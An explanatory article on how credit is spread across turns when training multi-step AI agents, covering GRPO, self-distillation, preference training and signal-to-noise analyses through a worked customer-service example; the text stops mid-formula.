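# Dilution of corrective supervision in the training of multi-step AI agents

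## How agents are trained from feedback and where the problem arises

Dilution of corrective supervision is a problem in training AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps. When such an agent fails, it has usually made one or a few bad moves among many that were right or made no difference. A training method that corrects every move therefore applies most of its correction to moves that did not cause the failure. This may make the signal on the bad moves weaker or noisier than it should be, and it may discourage moves the agent should keep making. How much this harms training and where the feedback should go instead are open questions, and most of the experiments on them date from 2026.

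### Agents, turns and trajectories

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Sampling one token after another yields a reply. To turn a model into an agent, developers connect it to software that acts on its replies. The model receives a task and a description of its tools, such as a function that looks up an order. It writes its reasoning and then an action, which may be a tool call, a few lines of code or a message to a customer. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses as input for its next reply.

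One round of the loop is a turn. The full record of one attempt, everything the agent observed and did in order, is a trajectory. In the notation of Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-SD*, a paper on agent training from the Korean institute KAIST, a trajectory is

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T),$$

where $s_t$ is what the environment returns before turn $t$ (a tool's output, an error message, a customer's reply) and $a_t$ is the agent's action. The agent chooses $a_t$ given the whole history up to that point, $h_t = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t)$. An action is itself a string of tokens, sometimes thousands of them, so there are many small choices of wording inside each larger choice of what to do.

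Agent trajectories typically run from 10 to more than 100 turns and often contain 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this and related problems. By comparison, a model takes perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 tokens to answer a hard competition mathematics problem in a single reply. Yet the environment often supplies only one outcome reward at the end, 1 for success or 0 for failure. This is mostly because a program can check whether the final state of a database is right, but nobody has an easy, reliable way to check whether an individual turn was a good idea. Of the 42 papers that Zhang audited in full, 32 propose methods to address the lack of such a check.

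Six test environments recur in the research:

- BFCL v3, the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether an agent calls functions correctly over several rounds of dialogue, for instance to book a flight and then insure it.
- AppWorld is a set of simulated everyday apps, among them a music player and a file system, which the agent operates by writing code; unit tests then inspect the state of the apps.
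- τ²-bench, from Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, simulates customer service in retail, airline and telecom settings, with a simulated user who in the telecom tasks has tools too.
- ALFWorld is a simulated household in which the agent plans and carries out chores, with up to 50 steps in an attempt.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the agent must search, click and find the product that an instruction describes.
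- GAIA is a collection of questions for general-purpose assistants that call for web browsing, file reading and other tools, each with a short answer that a program can check.

### An exchange that goes wrong at turn 4

Suppose a customer has received a white battery-powered desk lamp and wants the same lamp in black. The agent takes ten turns over it.

1. It looks up the customer's account.
2. It opens the order that contains the lamp.
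3. It fetches the list of available versions.
4. It settles on the black mains-powered lamp and calls up its product record. The customer wanted the black battery-powered one.
5. It checks that the chosen lamp is in stock, which it is.
6. It works out the difference in price.
7. It asks the customer to confirm an exchange for "the black lamp" at $6 extra, and the customer agrees.
8. It submits the exchange.
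9. It sends a confirmation with the full product name, and the customer replies that this is the wrong lamp.
10. It explains that the shop allows one exchange per order, and closes the conversation.

The attempt scores 0 because the database ends up with the wrong lamp. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports that an agent passes a retail task in τ²-bench only if the final database is correct and the user has been told everything they needed to know.

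Turns 1 to 3 were correct. Turn 4 is the failure-relevant turn, meaning that its action helped cause the failure and should have been different. Turns 5 to 10 follow from it and, taken individually, are mostly what a competent clerk would do after picking that lamp. Turn 7 is arguably also at fault, because a more careful agent would have given the full product name there and caught the mistake before submitting anything. The example treats turn 4 as the only fault, but this objection is valid, and similar ones arise in practice.

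Yeo and colleagues describe a similar case from BFCL v3, in which the agent was supposed to book a flight. It found a fare of $300 where the task had led it to expect $850, and at turn 4 it asked for confirmation instead of booking. The user carried on as if the booking existed. At turn 5 the agent tried to buy insurance with a made-up booking number, and at turn 7 it requested the invoice with the same number. Both calls returned "Booking not found". These errors have one root cause, but inventing a booking number also looks like a mistake in itself, so it isn't obvious whether to count one fault or three.

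### How training changes the probabilities of actions

Post-training is any training a model gets after it has learned to predict text in general. The model can be treated as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action $a$ a probability in each situation $s$. This is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. Suppose that at turn 4 the policy gives the mains lamp a probability of 0.75 and the battery lamp 0.25. Training should reverse those odds, and preferably leave the probability of the account lookup at turn 1 unchanged.

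The most common tool is the policy gradient, which goes back to the REINFORCE algorithms of Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. For every action the agent took, the training program computes which small change to the weights would make that action more likely in that situation. It then moves the weights in that direction if things went well and in the opposite direction if they went badly, by an amount that depends on how well or how badly. The textbook by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the general shape as

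$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient $g_t$ is a direction in weight space, and $\Psi_t$ is the number that scores the action. The contributions of all the turns add up to a single update to the shared weights. For policy-gradient methods, the dispute about dilution is over which turns should have a nonzero $\Psi_t$ and how large it should be.

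In theory the best choice is the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the agent's expected score in situation $s$ before it acts and $Q(s,a)$ is its expected score after it takes action $a$. Suppose the score in the lamp exchange depends only on which lamp the agent picks. The expected score is then 0.25 before turn 4, and no sensible action at turns 1 to 3 changes it, so those turns have an advantage of zero. Picking the mains lamp at turn 4 lowers the expected score to 0, an advantage of −0.25. If we ignore any chance of rescue at turn 7, the attempt has now failed and no later action changes the score, so turns 5 to 10 also have an advantage of zero.

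Nobody hands the training program these numbers, however. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, estimates $V$ with a second large model, which takes up memory and is hard to train well. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

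$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the agent tries the lamp exchange four times, succeeding once and failing three times in the way described, for scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failed attempt gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5, and some variants skip the division, but the argument is the same.) GRPO gives every token in an attempt that attempt's value, so all ten turns of a failed exchange get −0.58.

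This value is correct for turn 4, because it equals the true advantage of −0.25 divided by 0.433. The other nine turns should have received zero. The original objective also averages over the tokens of each attempt, so if the ten turns are equally long, turn 4 accounts for a tenth of that attempt's contribution to the update. Zhang describes the same problem in a longer trajectory, where one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

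Training can also misassign credit when an attempt succeeds. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue et al., 2025) gives the example of a WebShop attempt in which the agent opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and completes the task. GRPO rewards the wrong click as much as the right one.

GRPO can still learn the task. If all four lamp attempts open with the same three turns, those turns get +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which adds up to zero, as it should. The pushes on turns 5 to 10 don't cancel within the group, because the successful attempt never had the wrong lamp in its conversation. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) shows that the pushes on turns like these also average out over many groups, but add noise to every update. If all four attempts fail, GRPO learns nothing from the group, because every score equals the mean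 and so every advantage is zero.

An advantage also carries no information about what the agent should have done instead. It can make the mains lamp less likely, but the agent has to hit on the battery lamp by itself in some other attempt. Distillation fills that gap by training one model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation the two are the same model (or nearly; the teacher may be a slowly updated copy), and the teacher has something extra in its input, such as a note on what went wrong. With such a note it is a feedback-conditioned teacher. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which is zero when the two distributions agree. For the action at turn $i$, Yeo and colleagues minimise

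$$\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(q_t)\big), \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i, a_{i,<t}), \quad q_t = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i, f_i, a_{i,<t}),$$

where $p_t$ is the student's prediction for token $t$ of the action, $q_t$ is the teacher's, $f_i$ is the feedback, $a_{i,<t}$ is the part of the action already written, and sg (for stop-gradient) holds the teacher's prediction fixed so that only the student moves. If the student gives the two lamps 0.75 and 0.25, and the teacher, with the note in its input, gives them 0.10 and 0.90, the divergence is about 1.19. On a turn where the note makes no difference to the prediction, the divergence is zero and the turn adds nothing to the update. This matters for the argument about dilution, since a distillation loss on an irrelevant turn does harm only to the extent that the feedback shifts the teacher there.

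Training on preference pairs is the remaining method that comes up often. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$, and the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

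Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the model, $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to that copy, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a larger effect for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The formula doesn't fix the length of a response. For the lamp exchange, $y_l$ could be the whole failed conversation, or it could be turn 4 alone with the first three turns as the prompt. Choosing between them raises the question of placement again.

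### The same ten turns under other kinds of feedback

The table compares GRPO with three alternatives on one failed lamp exchange. The entries for the judge are guesses about a typical judge and would vary with its instructions.

| Turns | True advantage | GRPO | Per-turn judge | Full-trajectory teacher | One-turn correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0 | −0.58 each | good scores | trains on all three | nothing |
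| 4 | −0.25 | −0.58 | probably a good score | trains on it | trains on it |
| 5–8 | 0 | −0.58 each | good scores | trains on all four | nothing |
| 9–10 | 0 | −0.58 each | bad scores | trains on both | nothing |

A per-turn judge is a language model that scores every action separately. Yeo and colleagues compare their method with OpenClaw-RL, whose judge uses the response immediately after each action to produce a score for the turn and a written hint for a feedback-conditioned teacher. At turn 4, that response is a valid product record. The first sign of trouble is the customer's complaint after turn 9, so the judge may well give a low score to an honest confirmation message and miss the actual mistake. A judge with the customer's original request in its prompt could compare the two lamps and catch the error at turn 4, though it would still have to score all ten turns to find that one error.

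With a full-trajectory teacher, a single note about the whole failure ("the customer wanted the battery-powered lamp") goes at the top of the conversation, and the student trains towards the teacher on all ten turns. Yeo and colleagues adapted this baseline from SDPO, a self-distillation method that Jonas Hübotter and colleagues designed for single replies. At turn 4 it works as intended. At turns 1 to 3 the right action is the same with or without the note, so any difference between student and teacher is presumably only in wording.

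From turn 5 on, the teacher's input contains both a note that the battery lamp was the right choice and a conversation in which the agent has already picked the other lamp. The teacher might predict that the agent will apologise and go back, or that it will carry on regardless. Yeo and colleagues argue that such targets mostly reflect the accumulated mismatch between the note and the conversation, and are a poor guide to the intended correction.

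The phrase comes from an explanation of this baseline's results. In May 2026, Yeo and colleagues wrote that full-trajectory distillation can "dilute corrective supervision across irrelevant or already-correct actions". This is an interpretation of a table of test scores, and the paper does not measure dilution separately. A month later, Pernot and Retault used the similar term "signal dilution" more narrowly, for the noise that inconsequential turns add to updates like GRPO's. Both are versions of the credit-assignment problem, which is how to decide how much each of many actions contributed to one final result. Pernot and Retault trace this problem to Marvin Minsky's work of 1961.

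A one-turn correction, the simplest form of what Yeo and colleagues propose, starts from the complete failed conversation. A model reviews the conversation, identifies turn 4 as the one to correct, and writes a note for that turn only. The teacher's input is the history up to turn 4 plus the note. The loss covers only the tokens of turn 4, so it excludes the account lookup and the stock check. The method depends on identifying the right turn. If the reviewing model chooses turn 9, where the complaint appears, the agent learns to reword its confirmation messages but keeps picking the mains lamp.

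## How spreading feedback weakens or misdirects an update

Training on all ten turns of the failed lamp exchange can do harm in three ways, and researchers have called each of them dilution. Turn 4 may get a smaller share of the update than it would alone. The other nine turns may add random variation that hides the correction. Or the feedback on those turns may be wrong, so that the model learns something it shouldn't. A higher learning rate can make up for a smaller share, and more data can make up for random variation, but neither helps when the feedback is wrong.

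### A smaller share of the update

Under GRPO, turn 4 of a failed attempt contributes $-0.58\,g_4$ to the update. How much of this remains depends on how the software combines the turns. For simplicity, suppose the ten turns are equally long, each gradient $g_t$ has length 1, and the gradients of different turns are at right angles. The table gives the length of turn 4's contribution.

| How the software combines the turns | All ten turns trained | Only turn 4 trained |
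|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average over the trained tokens | 0.058 | 0.58 |
| Sum, then clip to length 1 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Summing the ten turns' contributions leaves turn 4's unchanged, while averaging divides it by ten. Gradient clipping has an effect between these two. This common safeguard, as *Adafactor* (2018) describes it, scales the gradient down whenever its length exceeds a fixed threshold. Here the ten contributions add up to a vector of length 1.83, so clipping to 1 multiplies each of them by 0.55. If all ten pointed the same way, the sum would have length 5.8, and clipping would reduce turn 4's contribution to a length of only 0.1. In practice, training software clips the gradient of a whole batch of attempts, but irrelevant turns take up part of the permitted length there too.

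The result in the averaging row depends on what the software divides by. If it ignores the other nine turns but still divides by the length of the whole attempt, turn 4 stays at 0.058. Two implementations of "train only on the faulty turn" can therefore differ tenfold in the size of their gradients, which matters when comparing methods.

A uniform reduction like this probably matters less than it seems. Most developers train language models with Adam or a close relative, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (2020) quotes Adam's inventors, Kingma and Ba, as saying that rescaling the gradient doesn't change the size of the updates. Dividing every gradient by ten therefore has almost no effect. But Adam can't correct the relative weight of different turns. If the mistake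 at turn 4 and the stock check at turn 5 both affect the same parameter, they count equally.

Relative weight also varies between attempts. The original GRPO averages within each attempt and then across attempts, while many later versions average over all the tokens in the group at once. Suppose the successful lamp exchange takes 7 turns and the three failed ones take 10 each. Under the original rule, each turn of a failed attempt has a weight of 0.58/10, or 0.058. If a failed attempt took 40 turns instead, the agent's choice of lamp at turn 4 would have a weight of only 0.014, about a quarter of what the same mistake has in a 10-turn attempt.

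Averaging over all tokens removes that problem but gives the three failures more total weight (3 × 10 × 0.58, or about 17) than the success (7 × 1.73, or about 12). Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call this sign-length coupling. *EviRover* (2026) includes a short proof that the imbalance equals $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(L, A)$, where $N$ is the number of attempts, $L$ their length and $A$ their advantage, so it appears whenever length correlates with outcome, as it does if failing agents keep searching. Unusually long attempts also count for more than the others, which reduces the effective number of attempts in an update from $N$ to $N/(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$, where CV is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. Lambert describes another option, dividing every attempt by the same constant. This keeps the weight of a turn independent of the length of its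 attempt but leaves the imbalance between long failures and short successes.

The choice between the two averaging rules has had modest effects in training on single replies. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems, peak accuracy under the two rules differed by at most 1.4 percentage points, and which rule did better depended on the model and the training data. Agent trajectories vary more in length than single replies, so the effect may well be larger when training agents.

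Better evidence that the share of training weight matters for agents comes from comparing tokens within a single turn. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted tokens in three small puzzle games and WebShop, and found that actions made up only 2.6% to 15.3% of what the model wrote. The rest was reasoning. They gave each reasoning token a weight $\alpha$ below 1, gave extra weight to action tokens where a frozen copy of the model was uncertain, and divided by the sum of the weights to keep the overall size of the loss the same. In the Sokoban puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model, where actions are 3.9% of tokens, setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 would raise their share of the weight to 29%.

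The reweighting raised final success rates by an average of 17.0 percentage points under PPO and 34.6 under GRPO. In WebShop, the 3-billion-parameter model went from 22.7% to 36.7% strict success with PPO. These gains are large, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of share, because reducing the weight of reasoning tokens also removes whatever noise they add. The reweighting also moves weight from reasoning to action within every turn, good or bad, rather than towards the faulty turn.

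A smaller share of the update probably explains little of the result that the phrase "dilute corrective supervision" comes from. Yeo and colleagues' own method sums the loss over the tokens of the selected turns. If their full-trajectory baseline has a loss of the same form, adding nine more turns can reduce turn 4's contribution only through clipping and the optimizer. Most of the harm would then have to come from noise or bad targets.

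### Noise from turns that made no difference

Pernot and Retault, in a workshop paper of June 2026, give the most exact account of the noise. They divide the situations an agent meets into two kinds. A state is routine, under a given policy, if the final score has the same probability distribution whichever of its possible actions the policy takes there. Every other state is critical. Their example is a coding agent that is fixing a bug. Deciding whether the bug is in the parser or the optimizer is critical. Once the agent has decided to inspect the test failures, it can run the whole test suite or only the failing test, and its chance of fixing the bug is nearly the same. The decision density is

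$$\rho = \bar C / T,$$

where $\bar C$ is the average number of critical turns in an attempt and $T$ is the total number of turns.

In the lamp exchange, $\rho$ is 0.1 if only turn 4 matters. But which turns are critical depends on the policy. If the agent sometimes gives the full product name when it asks for confirmation at turn 7, some customers will catch the mistake, and turn 7 is critical as well. If the agent never gives the full name there, turn 7 is routine, even if giving it would look like an obvious improvement to a human reader.

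The central step is a proof that routine turns contribute nothing on average to a method like GRPO. At a routine state $s$, the attempt's advantage $\hat A$ has the same expected value, say $c$, whatever the agent does. The expected contribution of the turn is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\, g_t \mid s] = c \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = c\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = c\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

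The second equality uses the fact that a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is just the gradient of the probability. Probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. (The definition of a routine state asks for equal distributions, and not merely equal averages, because GRPO's advantage is a nonlinear function of the score.)

Suppose the agent checks the stock at turn 5 with a dedicated function 80% of the time and by reading the product page the other 20%, and that a single weight, the log-odds, controls this choice. The gradient for that weight is +0.2 when the agent uses the function and −0.8 when it reads the page. In a failed attempt, GRPO multiplies these by −0.58, which gives −0.12 in 80% of cases and +0.46 in the other 20%. These average to zero, but each failure still shifts how the agent checks stock one way or the other for no good reason.

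A turn-level method avoids this if it has an accurate critic, meaning an estimate of the expected score $V$ in each state. Its advantage at a routine turn is zero every time, so there is nothing to average out. To compare the two methods, Pernot and Retault use the signal-to-noise ratio of the update to a parameter $k$,

$$\mathrm{SNR}_k(\hat g) = \frac{|\mathbb{E}[\hat g_k]|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_k]}}.$$

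Now keep the number of critical turns fixed and add routine ones. The signal stays about the same size for both methods, since it comes only from critical turns. The variance of the turn-level update stays about the same too. But the variance of the trajectory-level update grows in proportion to $T$, because each routine turn adds its own roughly independent contribution. The noise, which is the square root of the variance, then grows as $\sqrt T$. Since $T = \bar C/\rho$,

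$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{\mathrm{turn}}}{\mathrm{SNR}_{\mathrm{traj}}} = \Theta(\rho^{-1/2}),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the two sides grow at the same rate, up to constant factors.

Suppose an attempt has 20 turns, 2 of them critical. Suppose also that every turn adds the same variance $v$ to the trajectory-level update, that only critical turns add variance to the turn-level update, and that both updates have the same signal. The variances are then $20v$ and $2v$, so the turn-level update's signal-to-noise ratio is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as high. Averaging over $n$ attempts improves the ratio by $\sqrt n$, so GRPO would need ten times as many attempts to match the turn-level update. The factor is also 3.2 for 20 critical turns in 200, but it is 1 for 20 in 20. Pernot and Retault conclude that the harm from spreading credit depends on decision density rather than task length, which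 people often blame. Dividing the whole update by the attempt's length doesn't change the ratio, because it shrinks signal and noise equally.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The critical part of the task stays equally hard as routine turns are added, with a signal that neither vanishes nor explodes.
- The number of routine turns grows with the length of the attempt, and attempts with many routine turns still have nonzero advantages. This fails when every attempt in a group gets the same score.
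- The policy still varies its behaviour on routine turns. If it always does the same thing there, the gradient is zero and so is the noise. Policies often become more deterministic late in training, which would shrink the gap.
- The gradients of different routine turns don't line up over long stretches.
- The critic is perfect.

When the second or third assumption fails, the gap between the methods is smaller than the formula predicts. In real tasks, most routine states are also only approximately routine. Pernot and Retault therefore treat $\rho^{-1/2}$ as an upper limit on how the advantage can grow. With language models, varied wording could widen the gap. An agent that always makes the same stock check may still phrase its reasoning differently each time, which would add noise even when the action never changes.

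They also work out what happens with a critic that makes unbiased errors. If $\sigma^2$ measures how much variance these errors add to the update per turn, the ratio becomes

$$\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho + \sigma^2}}\right).$$

Ignoring constant factors, the ratio for a task with $\rho = 0.1$ is 3.2 with a perfect critic, 2.2 when $\sigma^2$ is 0.1, and only 1 when $\sigma^2$ is 0.9. Once $\sigma^2$ is well above $\rho$, making critical decisions rarer brings little further gain. With $\sigma^2$ at 0.1, for example, reducing $\rho$ to 0.01 raises the ratio only to 3.0, whereas a perfect critic would give 10. Turn-level credit is therefore potentially most valuable when critical decisions are rare, but it also requires the most accurate critic in those tasks.

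The formula covers only errors that average out. Pernot and Retault note that a critic that is consistently wrong about certain turns "can misdirect the update rather than lowering its SNR". The per-turn judge in the lamp example has this kind of fault, because it would repeatedly give low scores to honest confirmation messages.

### The Diluted Doors experiments

Pernot and Retault tested the analysis in an artificial environment called Diluted Doors. The agent walks through a tree and makes four critical choices, each among four doors, only one of which is correct. Before the next choice it passes through $L$ routine states, where it picks one of four paths that all lead to identical subtrees. The score at the end is the fraction of doors it got right. The density is exactly $1/(1+L)$, so raising $L$ from 0 to 50 lowers the density from 1 to 1/51 without changing the choices that matter.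 The policy is a tiny transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with about 30,000 parameters.

In the first experiment they measured the two signal-to-noise ratios before any training, when they could calculate the perfect critic exactly. The ratio between them followed a power law in $\rho$ with a fitted exponent of −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5. Turn-level updates had 17.4 times the signal-to-noise ratio at $\rho = 1/51$ and 2.3 times at $\rho = 1$. The gap at $\rho = 1$ presumably arises because the trajectory-level method credits or blames each door for the agent's luck at the other three; routine turns play no part in it. Multiplying 2.3 by $\sqrt{51}$ gives 16.4, so the predicted law accounts for nearly all of the increase to 17.4.

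The second experiment measured actual learning, and the gap was much smaller. A seventeenfold advantage in initial signal-to-noise ratio became roughly a twofold advantage in training steps. At $\rho = 1$, both methods needed 76 to 78 steps to reach an average score of 0.9. At $\rho = 1/51$, the trajectory-level method needed about 225 steps and the turn-level method about 102. A seed-by-seed comparison gave a 2.1-fold difference, with an interval from 1.8 to 2.5. The fitted exponent for this speedup was −0.19.

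This may have several causes. The critic in the second experiment was an estimate, which added its own noise. The first experiment measured the gap only at the start of training, before the policy's behaviour on routine turns could change. The training program also used an optimizer related to Adam and clipped gradients at 1, so the step size depended on the noise as well as the signal. Whatever the explanation, the signal-to-noise ratio is a poor guide to how much training time a method will save.

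Counting training steps also understates the computation the turn-level method uses. Its critic estimated the value of every state the agent visited by playing on from there eight times. At $\rho = 1/51$ an attempt lasts 204 turns, so the estimates for one attempt require more than 1,600 additional partial attempts. Pernot and Retault's result therefore doesn't show that turn-level credit saves computation. They chose this critic to control its quality and don't present it as a practical method.

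They did not test any real language-model agent either, and nobody had measured $\rho$ in such agents when they wrote. In Diluted Doors, a wrong door also has no effect on later choices, whereas one wrong choice in the lamp exchange changes everything after it.

### Advice that no longer fits the situation

From turn 5 on, the full-trajectory teacher's note conflicts with what has happened in the conversation. At turn 8, where the agent submits the exchange, the teacher might favour submitting one for the battery lamp, whose product number nobody has looked up, or asking the customer to start again. Either way, the update misdirects the student towards an action that made sense for a different conversation.

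Spreading feedback doesn't always weaken or misdirect an update. A teacher that goes back, looks up the battery lamp and apologises for the mix-up is showing the student how to recover from a mistake, which agents need to know. Much depends on whether the student could have noticed the problem by itself. The customer's request is in the lamp conversation, so an agent could learn to reread it before submitting an exchange. If the note contains information that appears nowhere in the conversation, the student can only learn to guess.

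Gui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart*, looked for the effect of errors in 456 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Their teacher was a separate, larger model with no hindsight note. They defined the teacher's endorsement of a turn as the average log-probability it gave to the student's tokens. They then aligned 267 failed attempts by their first error, meaning the first turn where the student departed from the reference solution, and subtracted the average endorsement for each turn number so that position alone couldn't produce a pattern. Endorsement was flat before the first error, fell at the error and stayed low afterwards, with a difference of 0.30 standard deviations between before and after.

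That is a small effect by the usual conventions. Low endorsement also doesn't mean the advice is bad, since a good teacher should disagree with an agent that continues down the wrong path. Tests of whether the advice is useful give more direct evidence. Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distill Until Divergence*, found that the shifts from one kind of hindsight advice correlated with the quality of the agent's actions at 0.59 before the error and 0.01 after it. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher took over partway through the student's answers and tried to finish them. On incorrect answers, it succeeded much less often the later it took over. Some of this decline is expected because a late start leaves less room for repair, but a teacher that can't reach the right answer from a given point is a doubtful guide to the next step.

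Researchers disagree about whether the mismatch between teacher and student starts with an error or builds up gradually. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that the teacher's perplexity on the student's text rises steadily along the trajectory, meaning that the teacher gives the text lower and lower probability. Gui and colleagues found that average endorsement hardly changed over the first 13 turns. They attribute this to their models' prompt format, which drops the reasoning from earlier turns, so the teacher sees little of the student's writing. Both findings could be right for their own set-ups. If an error triggers the mismatch, the turns before it are safe to train on, and it is reasonable to cut off the rest. If the mismatch grows with length, even a long correct stretch may become unreliable for training.

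### Why more data cures noise but not misdirection

Suppose $g^\ast$ is the update that would be best for the agent and $\hat g_n$ is the update that training computes from $n$ independent attempts. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_n - g^\ast\|^2 = \|b\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance from one attempt and $b$ is the bias, the difference between the average update and the right one. Let the right update have length 1, the noise in one attempt have a standard deviation of 10, and the bias have length 0.5. With 100 attempts the noise is as large as the signal. With 10,000 it is a tenth as large, and the bias is still 0.5. Routine turns under GRPO add to $\sigma^2$. A teacher that gives the same unsuitable advice after every wrong lamp adds to $b$.

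Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, derive a similar split for distillation in agents. They compare the loss that training actually uses, $\mathcal L$, with an ideal loss $\mathcal R^\ast$, which would have perfect targets in exactly the situations the student meets. For a single task with all turns weighted equally, their bound is

$$|\mathcal R^\ast - \mathcal L| \le \sum_t \Big( 2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_t, \mu_t) + \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu_t}[\epsilon_t(h)] \Big).$$

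Here $d_t$ is the distribution of histories the student reaches at turn $t$, and $\mu_t$ is the distribution used in training. TV is a distance between them that runs from 0 to 1, and $B$ is the largest value the ideal loss can take. The last term, $\epsilon_t(h)$, is the error from using the teacher's prediction instead of the perfect target after history $h$.

Training on the student's own attempts makes $\mu_t$ equal to $d_t$, so the distance term disappears. The teacher's error remains, and may even grow, because the student's mistakes lead to histories that the teacher would rarely produce. The bound doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Because it is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that the teacher's error is large in any given case. But *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* also reports that longer training did not bring down the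 rising perplexity, which is some evidence that the problem persists.

Designers sometimes accept bias to reduce noise. In distillation, the exact gradient of the usual objective multiplies each token's gradient by the sum of all later differences between teacher and student. This is unbiased, but Gui and colleagues cite a worst-case variance that grows with the fourth power of the sequence length. The common version uses only the difference at the token itself. It is biased, but its worst-case variance grows with the square of the length. This tradeoff is often sensible for long trajectories. The same reasoning could justify full-trajectory feedback when the advice after an error is only slightly off and there are few attempts to learn from.

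### When routine turns stop cancelling

The proof that routine turns average out assumes that the actions come from the current policy and that the number multiplying their gradients depends only on the scores. In practice, GRPO can violate both assumptions.

Dividing by the length of the attempt breaks the condition about scores. Suppose that after choosing the wrong lamp, the agent can take a short or a long route to the same failure. Both routes get an advantage of −0.58, but the division makes the penalty per token smaller on the long one, so training systematically favours it. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this tendency for single replies, where correct answers get shorter and incorrect ones longer. The paper suggests that the effect on GRPO is fairly small because positive and negative samples roughly balance.

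The condition about the current policy fails when a training program takes several steps on the same batch, because the first step changes the policy. Pernot and Retault took one step per batch in their experiments, which avoided this problem. The proof also covers only the average effect of routine turns, so it doesn't guarantee that lowering the probability of a failed attempt leaves good behaviour unaffected. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalising incorrect answers to mathematics problems sometimes lowered the probability of correct ones, or barely raised it.

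Preference training on a fixed set of trajectories departs much further from these conditions. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) writes out the gradient of the DPO loss for a pair. With signs arranged to show the direction in which the weights move, it is

$$\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the margin by which the model already prefers $y_w$, relative to the reference model. When $y_w$ and $y_l$ are whole trajectories, each log-probability is a sum over turns, and one coefficient multiplies them all. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the method, since every intermediate action gets the same supervision whatever it contributed.

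When a successful lamp exchange is paired with a failed one, the updates from their identical opening turns cancel, as they do within a GRPO group. The updates from turns 5 to 10 of the failed exchange don't cancel, so training makes all the actions in those turns less likely, including the stock check and the price calculation.

Under GRPO such pushes average out because the policy's own probabilities weight them. In a fixed data set, the weights are the frequencies $q(a \mid s)$ with which actions occur in the data, and the sum

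$$\sum_a q(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

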